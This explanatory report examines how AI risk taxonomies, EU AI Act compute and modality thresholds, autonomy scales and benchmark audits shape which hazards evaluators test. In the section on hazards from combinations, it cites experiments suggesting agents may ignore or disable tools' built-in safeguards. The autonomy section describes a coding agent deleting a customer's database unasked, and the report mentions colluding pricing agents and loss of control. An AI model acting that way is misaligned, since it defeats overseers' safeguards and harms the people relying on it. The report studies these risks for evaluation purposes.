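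To test how a category list affects what red teams find, researchers would have to give several teams the same model and the same amount of time, then randomly assign each team a list by modality, a list by cause or no list. Without random assignment, the teams that choose to work without a list might be more experienced and find more hazards for that reason. Scoring teams by how many categories of the modality list they covered would unfairly favor the teams that received that list. Judges who don't know which team had which list could instead remove duplicate findings, rate the severity of the rest and sort them under both lists.

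Teams without a list would still bring their own categories from earlier work, but including them would show whether an incomplete list is worse than none. The first car experiment can't show this because all three groups of students saw a tree of some kind. The full tree reminded people of causes that those with a short tree neglected. A red team's list might likewise remind its members of some hazards while drawing their attention away from others.

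## AI taxonomies organised by modality and architecture

Developers know how they built a model and what kinds of data it handles before anyone tests it. Modality and architecture therefore appeal to lawmakers, who need to say in advance which models their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act uses both to identify "general-purpose" models, and this classification affects which developers have to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

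"Architecture" can mean several things, so the table splits it into four axes.

| Axis | What it groups together | Tests that follow naturally | Hazards it separates or drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | Models with the same kind of input or output | Voice imitation for audio, fake footage for video | One fraud that uses text, voice and video falls into three categories |
| Model type | Models with the same internal design | Faults typical of that design | The same misuse of two differently built models |
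| Training compute | Models that took a similar amount of computation to train | Broad tests of the largest models | Small specialised models with dangerous skills |
| Open or closed weights | Models that anyone can download | Whether safeguards survive further training | Misuse that doesn't require the weights |
| Model alone or system with tools | Bare models, or complete products | Questions for a bare model, long tasks for a product | Skills that appear only when a user adds a tool |

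The EU's rules on faked content show how classifying by modality can put the same harm under different rules. The AI Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that would falsely appear authentic, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). This definition covers a fabricated recording of a mayor taking a bribe but not a fabricated transcript of the same conversation. A company that publishes the transcript to inform the public may still have to disclose that AI wrote it, but under a different rule. A newer ban is organised by harm and covers AI systems that produce sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent.

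### The EU definition of a general-purpose model

The Act itself defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into other products. A company could argue for a long time about whether its own model fits that description. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

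- Training the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

The guidelines use compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (or weights) and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text on which the model trains. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. Another with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under it, although it has more than six times as many parameters.

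Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, points out that the draft guidelines had suggested a threshold of 10²². That would have included both models. The European Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its smaller examples, which universities and non-profits had built purely for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover. The threshold therefore reflects a view about who the law should apply to, as well as an estimate of how much compute a model needs to be general.

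The guidelines argue that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and gives it a wider range of abilities than any other modality. They say image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but include them because they can produce a wide variety of content.

Both parts of the criterion allow exceptions. A speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets the criterion but is not general-purpose, because it does only one job. A music generator that meets the criterion because it sings lyrics is not general-purpose either, for the same reason. A model that fails the criterion can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually general. Difficult cases therefore still require someone to judge what the model can do, which the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

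Readers can easily overlook these exceptions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a comparison of official definitions, presents the criterion as the definition of a general-purpose model and omits the word "indicative". Carro and colleagues warned of the same mistake in evaluation, where a convenient formula replaces the quality it was meant to measure.

A developer's obligations depend on a second classification. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only models with "systemic risk" require safety evaluations and adversarial testing, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add others. A model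 that isn't general-purpose cannot be in this class, however dangerous it is. These distinctions now have practical consequences, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

### A language model, a video generator and a robot

Language models are easy to classify. A model trained on a broad range of text using 10²⁴ FLOP is almost certainly general-purpose. If training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must also assess systemic risks, including biological attacks.

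A video generator that works from text prompts also counts as general-purpose if it is trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks. It is less clear whether a model that animates photographs without any text counts. The criterion mentions only text-to-video, yet the European Commission treats a model that sharpens images as meeting it, and such a model doesn't need text either. These rules don't require the developer of a general-purpose video generator trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP to test how convincing its fakes are, unless the Commission places the model in the systemic-risk class.

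The criterion does not include movement as an output, so a model that only steers a robot arm does not meet it, regardless of compute. The closest examples in the guidelines, models for playing video games and for simulating physical systems, are both out of scope.

The answer may change if the developer trains an existing language model further on robot arm movements, because the result may still be able to write text. The European Commission explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the robot company added 5 × 10²³. That is a sixth of the original, so the robot company has no duties as a provider, and the original developer may never have tested the model with an arm attached.

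Other laws may cover the robot arm itself. According to Mayer Brown, in July 2026 the EU moved the AI requirements for machinery from the AI Act's direct scope to the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write them. Tests of a factory robot will then depend on its use as a machine, regardless of which model controls it.

### Protein and genome models

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, conclude that the guidelines exclude it because it handles no human language. They argue that it should be covered because it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They based this on their own judgement, not on tests, and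 they cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger.

They also report that the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about ten times the threshold. This is probably a mistake. With the 771 billion tokens they report, the guidelines' formula gives 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the smallest version and 4.5 × 10²³ for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. The formula is only a rough guide for protein models, but the reported figure is about 165 times its estimate for the smallest version. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) attributes the figure of 10²⁴ to the largest version, which fits much better.

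If that is right, then without the language requirement the largest version would meet the criterion, even though users can reach it only through an online service with safety filters. But the smallest version, which anyone can download, would still fail it on compute.

Hopkins suggests two ways to include such models without changing the law. The first is to count protein sequences as a language, since the guidelines never specify human language. Qureshi and colleagues think the guidelines leave little room for this reading, because they justify the language requirement by the ability to communicate and reason, and refer to speech as a kind of audio. The second is to use the exception for unusually general models. ESM3 can generate protein sequences, predict their shapes and label their functions, among other things. A biologist might count these as several tasks, and a regulator might count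 them all as protein design. The Act does not explain how to count tasks, and Goodman would have expected the answer to depend on who was counting and why.

The Act lists biological sequences among the things for the Commission to consider when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. But a model that handles only biological sequences will probably never reach that stage, because it must first qualify as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly, designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines. Parliament and the member states could also amend the Act so that a model could be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose, which would be more robust but slow.

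Genome models such as Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA, are in the same position. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that Evo 2's developer nevertheless carried out risk assessments and tests before release.

### Compute thresholds as classifiers

Other laws set different compute thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A 2023 US executive order used the same figure for "dual-use foundation models", as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU AI Act but would not count as a frontier model under SB 53.

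The thresholds are also proxies for different qualities. The lower EU threshold is meant to indicate generality, the range of tasks a model can do, while the higher ones are meant to identify the most capable models. In 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10²³ level and another 126 that might have reached it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Reaching that level does not show whether a model has any knowledge of virology.

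GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that compute strongly predicts what chatbots can do, but that it is an open question whether the same is true of biological tools. Epoch AI is more doubtful about biology because it thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress there more than compute does. The biological models for which Epoch AI has estimates used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so all fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

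A general-purpose model can also be more capable than its training compute suggests. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The European Commission lets them leave the larger model's training compute out of the small model's total, so the small model may gain skills from the larger one while its total stays too low to draw attention to them. Training compute also doesn't account for tools that a user connects later.

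### What surveys of biological models found

Epoch AI looked for biological models released since September 2024 and found 1,196, including frontier language models (the most advanced ones). It checked whether their developers had reported any of three precautions:

- 2.5% reported a risk assessment before release.
- 2.3% reported testing whether the model could do something dangerous.
- 3.2% reported safeguards of any kind.

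Language models make up 68% of the few models with reported tests, which leaves about nine among more than 1,100 specialised models. Safeguards were in place for 95% of the frontier language models and 1.4% of the rest.

The survey probably missed some precautions. A language model extracted most of the information from research papers, so a safeguard that appeared only on a website could go unrecorded. Staff checked every safeguard the language model found, which makes false reports less likely. Epoch AI also knows little about models that drug companies keep private. Many of the surveyed models may pose little danger, so the percentages may overstate how much the missing risk assessments matter.

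On that last point, another survey rated the tools for potential misuse. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post about that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that the survey found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological tools, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. About 14% of the best tools were therefore both risky and freely available. Only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

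The EU's definition does little to correct the imbalance, but none of this proves that it caused the shortage of tests. Universities build most of these models, often for research, while most of the largest language models come from companies that were already testing for biological dangers.

Modality also affects which safeguards are practical. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biological questions while answering legitimate ones. Evaluators can't give that test to a model whose only input is a protein sequence, because it can't take written questions. Only about 17 of the specialised models in Epoch AI's survey had safeguards, and these mostly involved extra training or removing dangerous sequences from the training data. If the weights are public, a user may be able to undo the removal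 by training the model on the missing sequences.

### Hazards that arise only from a combination

A user might upload a diagram of a pipe bomb and type, "List the parts and the order in which to assemble them." The same text would be harmless with a picture of a bookcase, and the diagram might be harmless with a question about a news story. An evaluator who tests text prompts and images separately could find nothing wrong with either.

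Testing every pair of prompt and image is rarely practical, because a thousand prompts and a thousand images form a million pairs. An evaluator can use a list of modalities as a reminder to test text with images, but not to choose which pairs to test. A list of harms would be more useful for that.

Tools create a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a language model working with biological software may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either one alone. The language model might know too little to design a protein, and the design software might be too difficult for a beginner to use. But the model can choose the software, prepare its input and explain the result. The brief cites a RAND test in which AI agents could already select and operate several biological tools. It also cites experiments suggesting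 that agents may ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards, so a safeguard that stops a person might not stop an agent.

The brief recommends testing agents and tools together. It draws mainly on the views of experts, many of them at AI companies, and calls its conclusions preliminary. It therefore gives stronger support for running such tests than for any estimate of the danger.

Two specialised models can form a similar pair without a language model. Hopkins gives the example of one model that writes a viral genome and another that predicts how virulent the virus would be. Someone could use the second to select the most dangerous designs from the first. Neither model has to be general-purpose, and a law that classifies each model separately has no obvious category for the pair.

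*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes searching for hazards by capability, domain knowledge and "affordances", such as access to tools, and then tracing how these could lead to harm. An evaluator who followed this method would have reason to ask what a model could do with protein-design software. But assessors have to estimate much of this themselves, so two teams could easily disagree.

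### The case for and against observable axes

People who classify models by modality will nearly always agree, because they can see the inputs and outputs. Estimating compute takes more work but is still mostly arithmetic. Under the guidelines, a developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so they can often notify the European Commission before a model exists and therefore before anyone could test its capabilities.

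These properties are also fairly hard to manipulate. Mayer Brown reports that the EU's draft guidance on high-risk uses relies heavily on how a provider describes a system in its instructions and sales material. A company can rewrite a manual much more easily than it can reduce the compute it has already used, although distillation is one way to avoid the compute count.

The main objection to classifying AI systems by modality or architecture is that the same harm can come from any type. A chatbot could explain a step in making a pathogen, a protein model could design a component, and a laboratory robot could carry out the work. Under the EU's rules, the developer of a large enough chatbot must test for biological danger, the protein model is probably exempt, and the robot may fall under machinery law.

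Testing a chatbot would not make up for failing to test a protein model. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguished general-purpose systems, which can give more people access to biological knowledge, from specialised tools, which may let experts do more harm than they could before. A trial of whether a chatbot helps beginners measures the first danger but could miss the second entirely.

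Regulators could keep the early warning and avoid this gap by using compute and modality to decide which developers must report a model, and a list of harms to decide what those developers test. The EU already does something close to this for models in its systemic-risk class. To include biological models, it would have to add biological sequences to the modalities in its first test and set a separate compute threshold for them, because the current one would probably still exclude the version of ESM3 that anyone can download.

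## AI taxonomies organised by autonomy, application and cause

Two systems with the same architecture, modality and training compute can differ in autonomy if one drafts emails for someone to check and the other sends them unchecked. If an email does harm, it also matters whether the company was using the system to reject job applicants or advise patients, and whether the harm came from a scammer, a bug or a manager who removed the check to save time.

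### Scales of autonomy

The best-known autonomy scale is the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for cars, which run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car drives itself under all conditions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts this scale to AI agents, systems that pursue goals with limited outside control. The table shortens the paper's definitions, in which the "principal" is whoever directs the agent. The last column adds tests that follow from these definitions but are not in the paper.

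| Level | Who does what | A test that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | The system acts only as the principal dictates | Does it follow each instruction? |
| A.1: restricted | It does one task, and the principal directly oversees the rest | How accurate is it at that task? |
| A.2: partial | It does several tasks, and the principal must be ready to take over | Do supervisors notice errors in time? |
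| A.3: intermediate | It does most tasks but needs the principal for critical decisions | Does it recognise a critical decision and ask? |
| A.4: high | It does every task, but only in certain circumstances | Does it notice when those circumstances no longer hold? |
| A.5: full | It does every task without oversight or control | Does it behave well when nobody can step in? |

The tests from A.2 to A.4 are mostly about handing over control. An ordinary benchmark would not measure this, because it gives credit for finished tasks. A coding agent could solve every problem on such a benchmark and still delete a customer's database without asking.

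The levels on this scale partly describe how people supervise a model, so the same model can be at different levels. A company can move an agent from A.3 to A.4 just by removing an approval step, and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

Autonomy alone also says little about how much damage a system could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore add three more scales, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy is how much the system can affect its environment, goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. They use the four scales to draw up profiles of existing systems:

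| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, so a test plan based only on autonomy would be the same for a Go program and an agent that can operate a computer. Scores on the other scales also affect which tests are needed. A system with high efficacy, such as a robot, needs an assessment of the physical harm it could cause. When goals are simple, evaluators can compare the output with the instructions, for instance by checking a summary against one that a person wrote. When goals are complex, people may be unable to judge the result directly, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest methods such as examining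 the model's internal workings. Generality affects whether evaluators can test within one sector or have to look for problems in many.

The efficacy scale combines a system's degree of control with one of three environments: simulated, physical, or "mediated", where the system affects the world only through people. This is a weakness for classifying current agents, because an agent that deletes files on a live server fits none of the three environments well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in the mediated group, but note that it can also act more directly through software.

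They also give simulated environments the lowest efficacy scores, on the assumption that the effects stay inside the simulation. The Hugging Face incident began with a benchmark, so evaluators need to test the containment before relying on a low score.

Raters may also disagree about the scores. AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy because it cannot change the rules of Go, but a rater who gave more weight to its complete mastery of the game could call its control comprehensive and give it a 3, the same score as Claude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy scale as initial guidance that needs refinement.

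*Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) also profiles agents on four attributes, but uses a different set: autonomy, decision-making complexity, adaptability and potential impact. A team using this set would have a clear reason to test whether an agent's behaviour changes as it gains experience, but less reason to test the agent outside its usual field.

### High-risk uses and local lists of harms

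The EU AI Act classifies some systems by application. It lists eight areas in which certain uses count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Providers must test that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose.

Listing AI systems by application leads to specific tests. Software that watches for cheating in exams is on the list, so an evaluator might measure how often it accuses honest students and whether it accuses disabled students more often. But a general chatbot that students use for homework is probably not on the list, although it may affect far more of their education.

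Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that general lists of harms need to be adapted to each sector, because a sector's norms can differ from those of society at large. They take the term "vernacularization" from human rights research, where it describes how a community reworks an outside principle to fit its own life. They contrast this with translation, in which specialists bring a finished list to a new setting and expect people there to accept it.

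Education is the main example. Schools share sensitive information about students with parents and welfare staff, and they monitor students more closely than most adults would tolerate, but students also need to be able to make mistakes without lasting exposure. On a general privacy test, an AI tutor might lose points for telling a parent about a failing grade but not for keeping a permanent record of every wrong answer. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of how many tests would change. Researchers could measure this by giving teachers and AI evaluators the same general list and comparing the tests they write.

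Somebody in each sector has to do the work of adapting lists to it. Kennedy and Vargas Campos point out that AI companies often leave this work to the sectors because people there understand the setting better, in the companies' view, but that poorly funded sectors such as education may not have staff trained to do it.

No sector may then be responsible for testing a capability that matters in many of them. Persuasion is a likely example. A hospital tests its chatbot for medical errors, a bank tests its own for unfair lending, and a school tests for wrong answers. All three may run on the same persuasive model, but none of these sectors specialises in persuasion. Suppose a thorough test would cost €100,000 and prevent €40,000 of losses in each of eight sectors. It would prevent €320,000 of losses in total, but no sector would have a financial reason to pay for it alone.

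The model's developer is the obvious candidate to run such a test, but under EU rules a model outside the systemic-risk class could be used in all eight sectors without being tested this way.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

People who classify AI risks by cause have often divided them into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, which leads policymakers to look for one person or system whose behaviour should have been different. In many situations, changing one party's behaviour would barely change the risk, because everyone else would still face the same incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural.

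Their historical example is the railways before the First World War. According to one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped start and widen the war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it made missiles and submarines easier to track. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

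An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that feature off. The engineers worried that oversensitive brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

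A test of the vision system alone might have found nothing seriously wrong. A test of the car as Uber was running it would have revealed that the brake was disabled. Evaluators would also have had to examine the company to find causes such as the pressure that led engineers to disable the brake, which could have led them to disable something else next.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later discussion of the structural category, notes that it overlaps with accidents and misuse. Restricting the category to risks where structural causes are especially important would leave its boundaries vague.

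The line between accident and misuse is also unclear. In the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), one commenter places negligence between the two, because a negligent developer doesn't intend the harm but doesn't take enough care to prevent it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Two evaluators could therefore agree on the facts of the Uber crash and still classify it differently. One might then recommend better sensors, and the other an audit of how the company approves safety changes.

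*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with what people want) and systemic risks. It treats accidents as an "amplifier" that makes the other risks worse. A team that wrote tests only for the three main categories could cover bioweapons and deceptive models without testing whether a self-driving car recognises a pedestrian. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes and use the categories mainly for explanation.

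### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks taken from other people's taxonomies. In August 2024 it held about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). It has since grown to 1,725 categories from 74 documents, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) sort by cause and by domain in *The AI Risk Repository*.

The causal taxonomy classifies risks by which entity causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and when it occurs. Each of the three has a residual category.

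| Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI: 42% | Intentional: 35% | Before deployment: 13% |
| Human: 38% | Unintentional: 35% | After deployment: 62% |
| Other: 20% | Other: 30% | Other: 25% |

The most common combination, a person intentionally causing harm after deployment, accounts for 18% of the risks. An AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment is second, at 14%. These roughly match the traditional ideas of misuse and accident, but together they account for less than a third of the risks.

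Slattery and colleagues based the causal taxonomy on one that Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016. His included a category for dangers from the environment, but coders used it only when a risk had no clear actor, and it became part of "other". Structural risks now have no category of their own. In the subdomain for competition between developers or states, for example, coders attributed 65% of risks to human decisions, 10% to AI and 25% to "other". Filtering the database by cause would therefore split the effects of competition across all three categories.

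The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. It began as a list of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas, including misinformation and malicious uses. When Slattery and colleagues tried to sort risks identified by other researchers into these areas, the ones that most often didn't fit were failures and limitations of AI systems, security weaknesses, and problems of competition and governance. They added a seventh domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations, which now holds 26% of the risks and appears in 78% of the documents.

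Several of the domains arguably describe causes, although Slattery and colleagues say that they classify risks by their effects. Coders marked between 82% and 89% of the risks in each subdomain of "Malicious actors & misuse" as intentional. A false story may mislead voters in the same way whether a chatbot made it up by mistake or a propagandist ordered it, but the taxonomy puts the mistake under misinformation and the propaganda under malicious actors. "Governance failure" is also more naturally a cause of harm than a harm.

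Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, give some support to this criticism. They distinguish harms from risk sources, which come earlier in the causal chain, and say that what the MIT database calls "risks" corresponds to their risk sources. They propose one taxonomy for harms and another for the dimensions of risk sources.

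The mixture matters when evaluators use the domains as a checklist. A test of factual accuracy would check off misinformation, and a test of whether the model refuses to write propaganda would check off malicious actors. Neither measures whether people believe what they read, which is the effect the two domains share.

The paper numbers cyberattacks and weapons as subdomain 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, but the project's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swaps the two numbers. A crosswalk that matched the two versions by number would count tests for phone scams as tests for cyberweapons.

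The average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. Just 7% of documents mention risks from several AI agents interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. These figures show which risks taxonomy writers have noticed, but not how likely or severe those risks are. One person coded each risk, and nobody has yet formally tested whether outside users would apply the categories the same way.

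### AI ethics and AI safety

Research communities also start from different lists of risks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers. The two researchers developed a taxonomy of risks and remedies for each field. One of them labelled every paper twice, first with its own field's categories and then with the combined set. That researcher saw only titles and abstracts, in random order.

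Ethics papers had long covered injustice and harms that people already experience, while safety papers mostly focused on possible dangers from future AI capabilities. Both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. An evaluator trained in ethics would probably start by checking a hiring system for discrimination, while one trained in safety might start by checking whether the underlying model can deceive people.

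Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field. They classified 95.4% as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. That description seems too strong, because a paper gets the lowest score if it never mentions the other field, and most technical papers have no reason to mention it. The comparison shows that the two fields study different things, but it can't show whether their categories caused the difference, because researchers choose a field partly for the problems they already care about.

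### Four systems on three axes

The next table classifies four imaginary systems by autonomy, application and cause. The autonomy levels come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and the causes use Slattery and colleagues' categories for entity and intent. Each cell also gives a hazard that an evaluator could easily miss by considering only that classification.

| System | Autonomy | Application | Cause |
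|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Intermediate. Missed: a user has it write malware, approving each step | Software development. Missed: the code it breaks controls hospital equipment | AI, unintentional. Missed: staff with a tight deadline approve its changes unread |
| Companion chatbot | Partial. Missed: a user comes to depend on it, although it only talks | Entertainment. Missed: a user asks it for help in a medical emergency | Other, unintentional. Missed: a scammer builds one to collect secrets |
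| Voice-cloning tool | Restricted. Missed: a fraudster uses it to impersonate a bank's customer | Film dubbing. Missed: a fake speech circulates before an election | Human, intentional. Missed: people stop trusting genuine recordings |
| Rival shops' pricing agents | High, for each agent. Missed: together they keep prices high | Retail. Missed: a failure spreads to suppliers and banks | AI, unintentional. Missed: replacing any one agent would change little |

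Other people might place these systems differently, and a hazard missing from one column may be obvious in another. For example, a team that sorts by cause and has a category for misuse would find it hard to overlook the malware. Autonomy is the least helpful axis for the chatbot and the voice tool, because both can do serious harm while a person stays in charge.

The pricing agents are hardest to place because all three axes describe one system at a time. Each agent could pass its own tests, and the high prices would appear only when evaluators ran several agents together. The MIT domain taxonomy's subdomain for multi-agent risks would give a team using it as a checklist a reminder to do this, but a team using a randomly chosen document from the 74 sources would probably have no such reminder.

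### Why crossing the axes is not enough

Using every axis at once can create far more categories than evaluators can usefully test. Suppose a company chooses four axes (modality, autonomy, application and cause) with five values each. That gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 cells. If one of the causes is structural pressure, 125 cells describe something that no test of a model can measure. If one of the autonomy levels is full autonomy, evaluators can't properly reproduce the conditions in 125 cells, because having someone watch who can stop the system is a form of oversight. The two groups share 25 cells, so 225 can't be tested properly and 400 remain. Some of these describe systems that nobody has built. Even at one day per cell, a team with 100 evaluator-days could cover only a quarter of the 400.

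Completing a grid won't reveal a value that its designers left out. If "biological sequences" is missing from the modalities, filling all 625 cells will not produce a test of a protein model. Adding that modality would create another 125 cells.

The grid also allows each hazard only one value per axis, but a real fraud may use text, voice and video. If a hazard can have one or more of the five values on each axis, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possibilities per axis and 31⁴ = 923,521 cells. Interactions between systems add more cases. Even with one value per axis, there are 195,625 ways to pair two agents, including pairs from the same cell.

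Labelling existing material along several axes takes relatively little work. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project that mapped more than 1,000 AI governance documents to taxonomies of risks, actors, industry sectors and stages of development, among others. The documents already existed, and each needed only a few labels. Evaluators could label their existing tests in the same way and look for labels that rarely appear together, but they would still have to decide which of those combinations are dangerous.

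Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Four axes form six pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 150. Each test covers six of these combinations, so 25 well-chosen tests can cover all 150 if every one of those tests is possible. But those tests would cover only a fifth of the 500 three-value combinations, so they could easily miss a hazard like the Hugging Face incident, which arose from three factors at once.

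## Audits of what AI benchmarks cover

Auditors can find which hazards have tests by collecting published benchmarks, labelling them with a taxonomy's categories and counting the labels. Some label every question, while others label each benchmark as a whole. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) labelled 194,955 questions with categories from the EU's Code of Practice. They concluded that widely used benchmarks barely test several of the dangers the Code treats as most serious.

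### Risks and their sources in the EU Code

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
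- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must always assess these four and must also look for other systemic risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

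The Code separately lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 "affordances" and other factors, such as the number of users and the level of human oversight. The capabilities are of several kinds, including offensive cyber skills, CBRN skills, operating autonomously and processing several modalities. The propensities include hallucination, discriminatory bias and colluding with other AI systems. The Code calls these lists non-exhaustive. Its description of loss of control mentions some sources, such as misalignment and self-replication, but the Code does not fully map the lists to the four risks.

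Prandi and colleagues used 13 of the capabilities and reduced the propensities to nine by combining misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values into one. They left out the capability to cause serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights and did not code affordances, so their counts can't show whether anyone tests for either.

### Labelling 194,955 questions

The researchers began with the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report using. They dropped tests of coding and mathematics, kept five others, and added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the companies' documents mentioned, to see whether a newer test would do better.

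| Benchmark | What it contains | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Questions that probe for social stereotypes | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 kinds of task that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from experts | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common false beliefs | 790 |

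Experts and three language models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so the researchers used it to label the whole collection. A question could receive more than one label.

The model found 104,640 questions that test for hallucination, 56,249 for bias and 36,258 for unreliable performance. It found only 31 for offensive cyber capability, 17 for CBRN and 5 for autonomy. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research, or whether it tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

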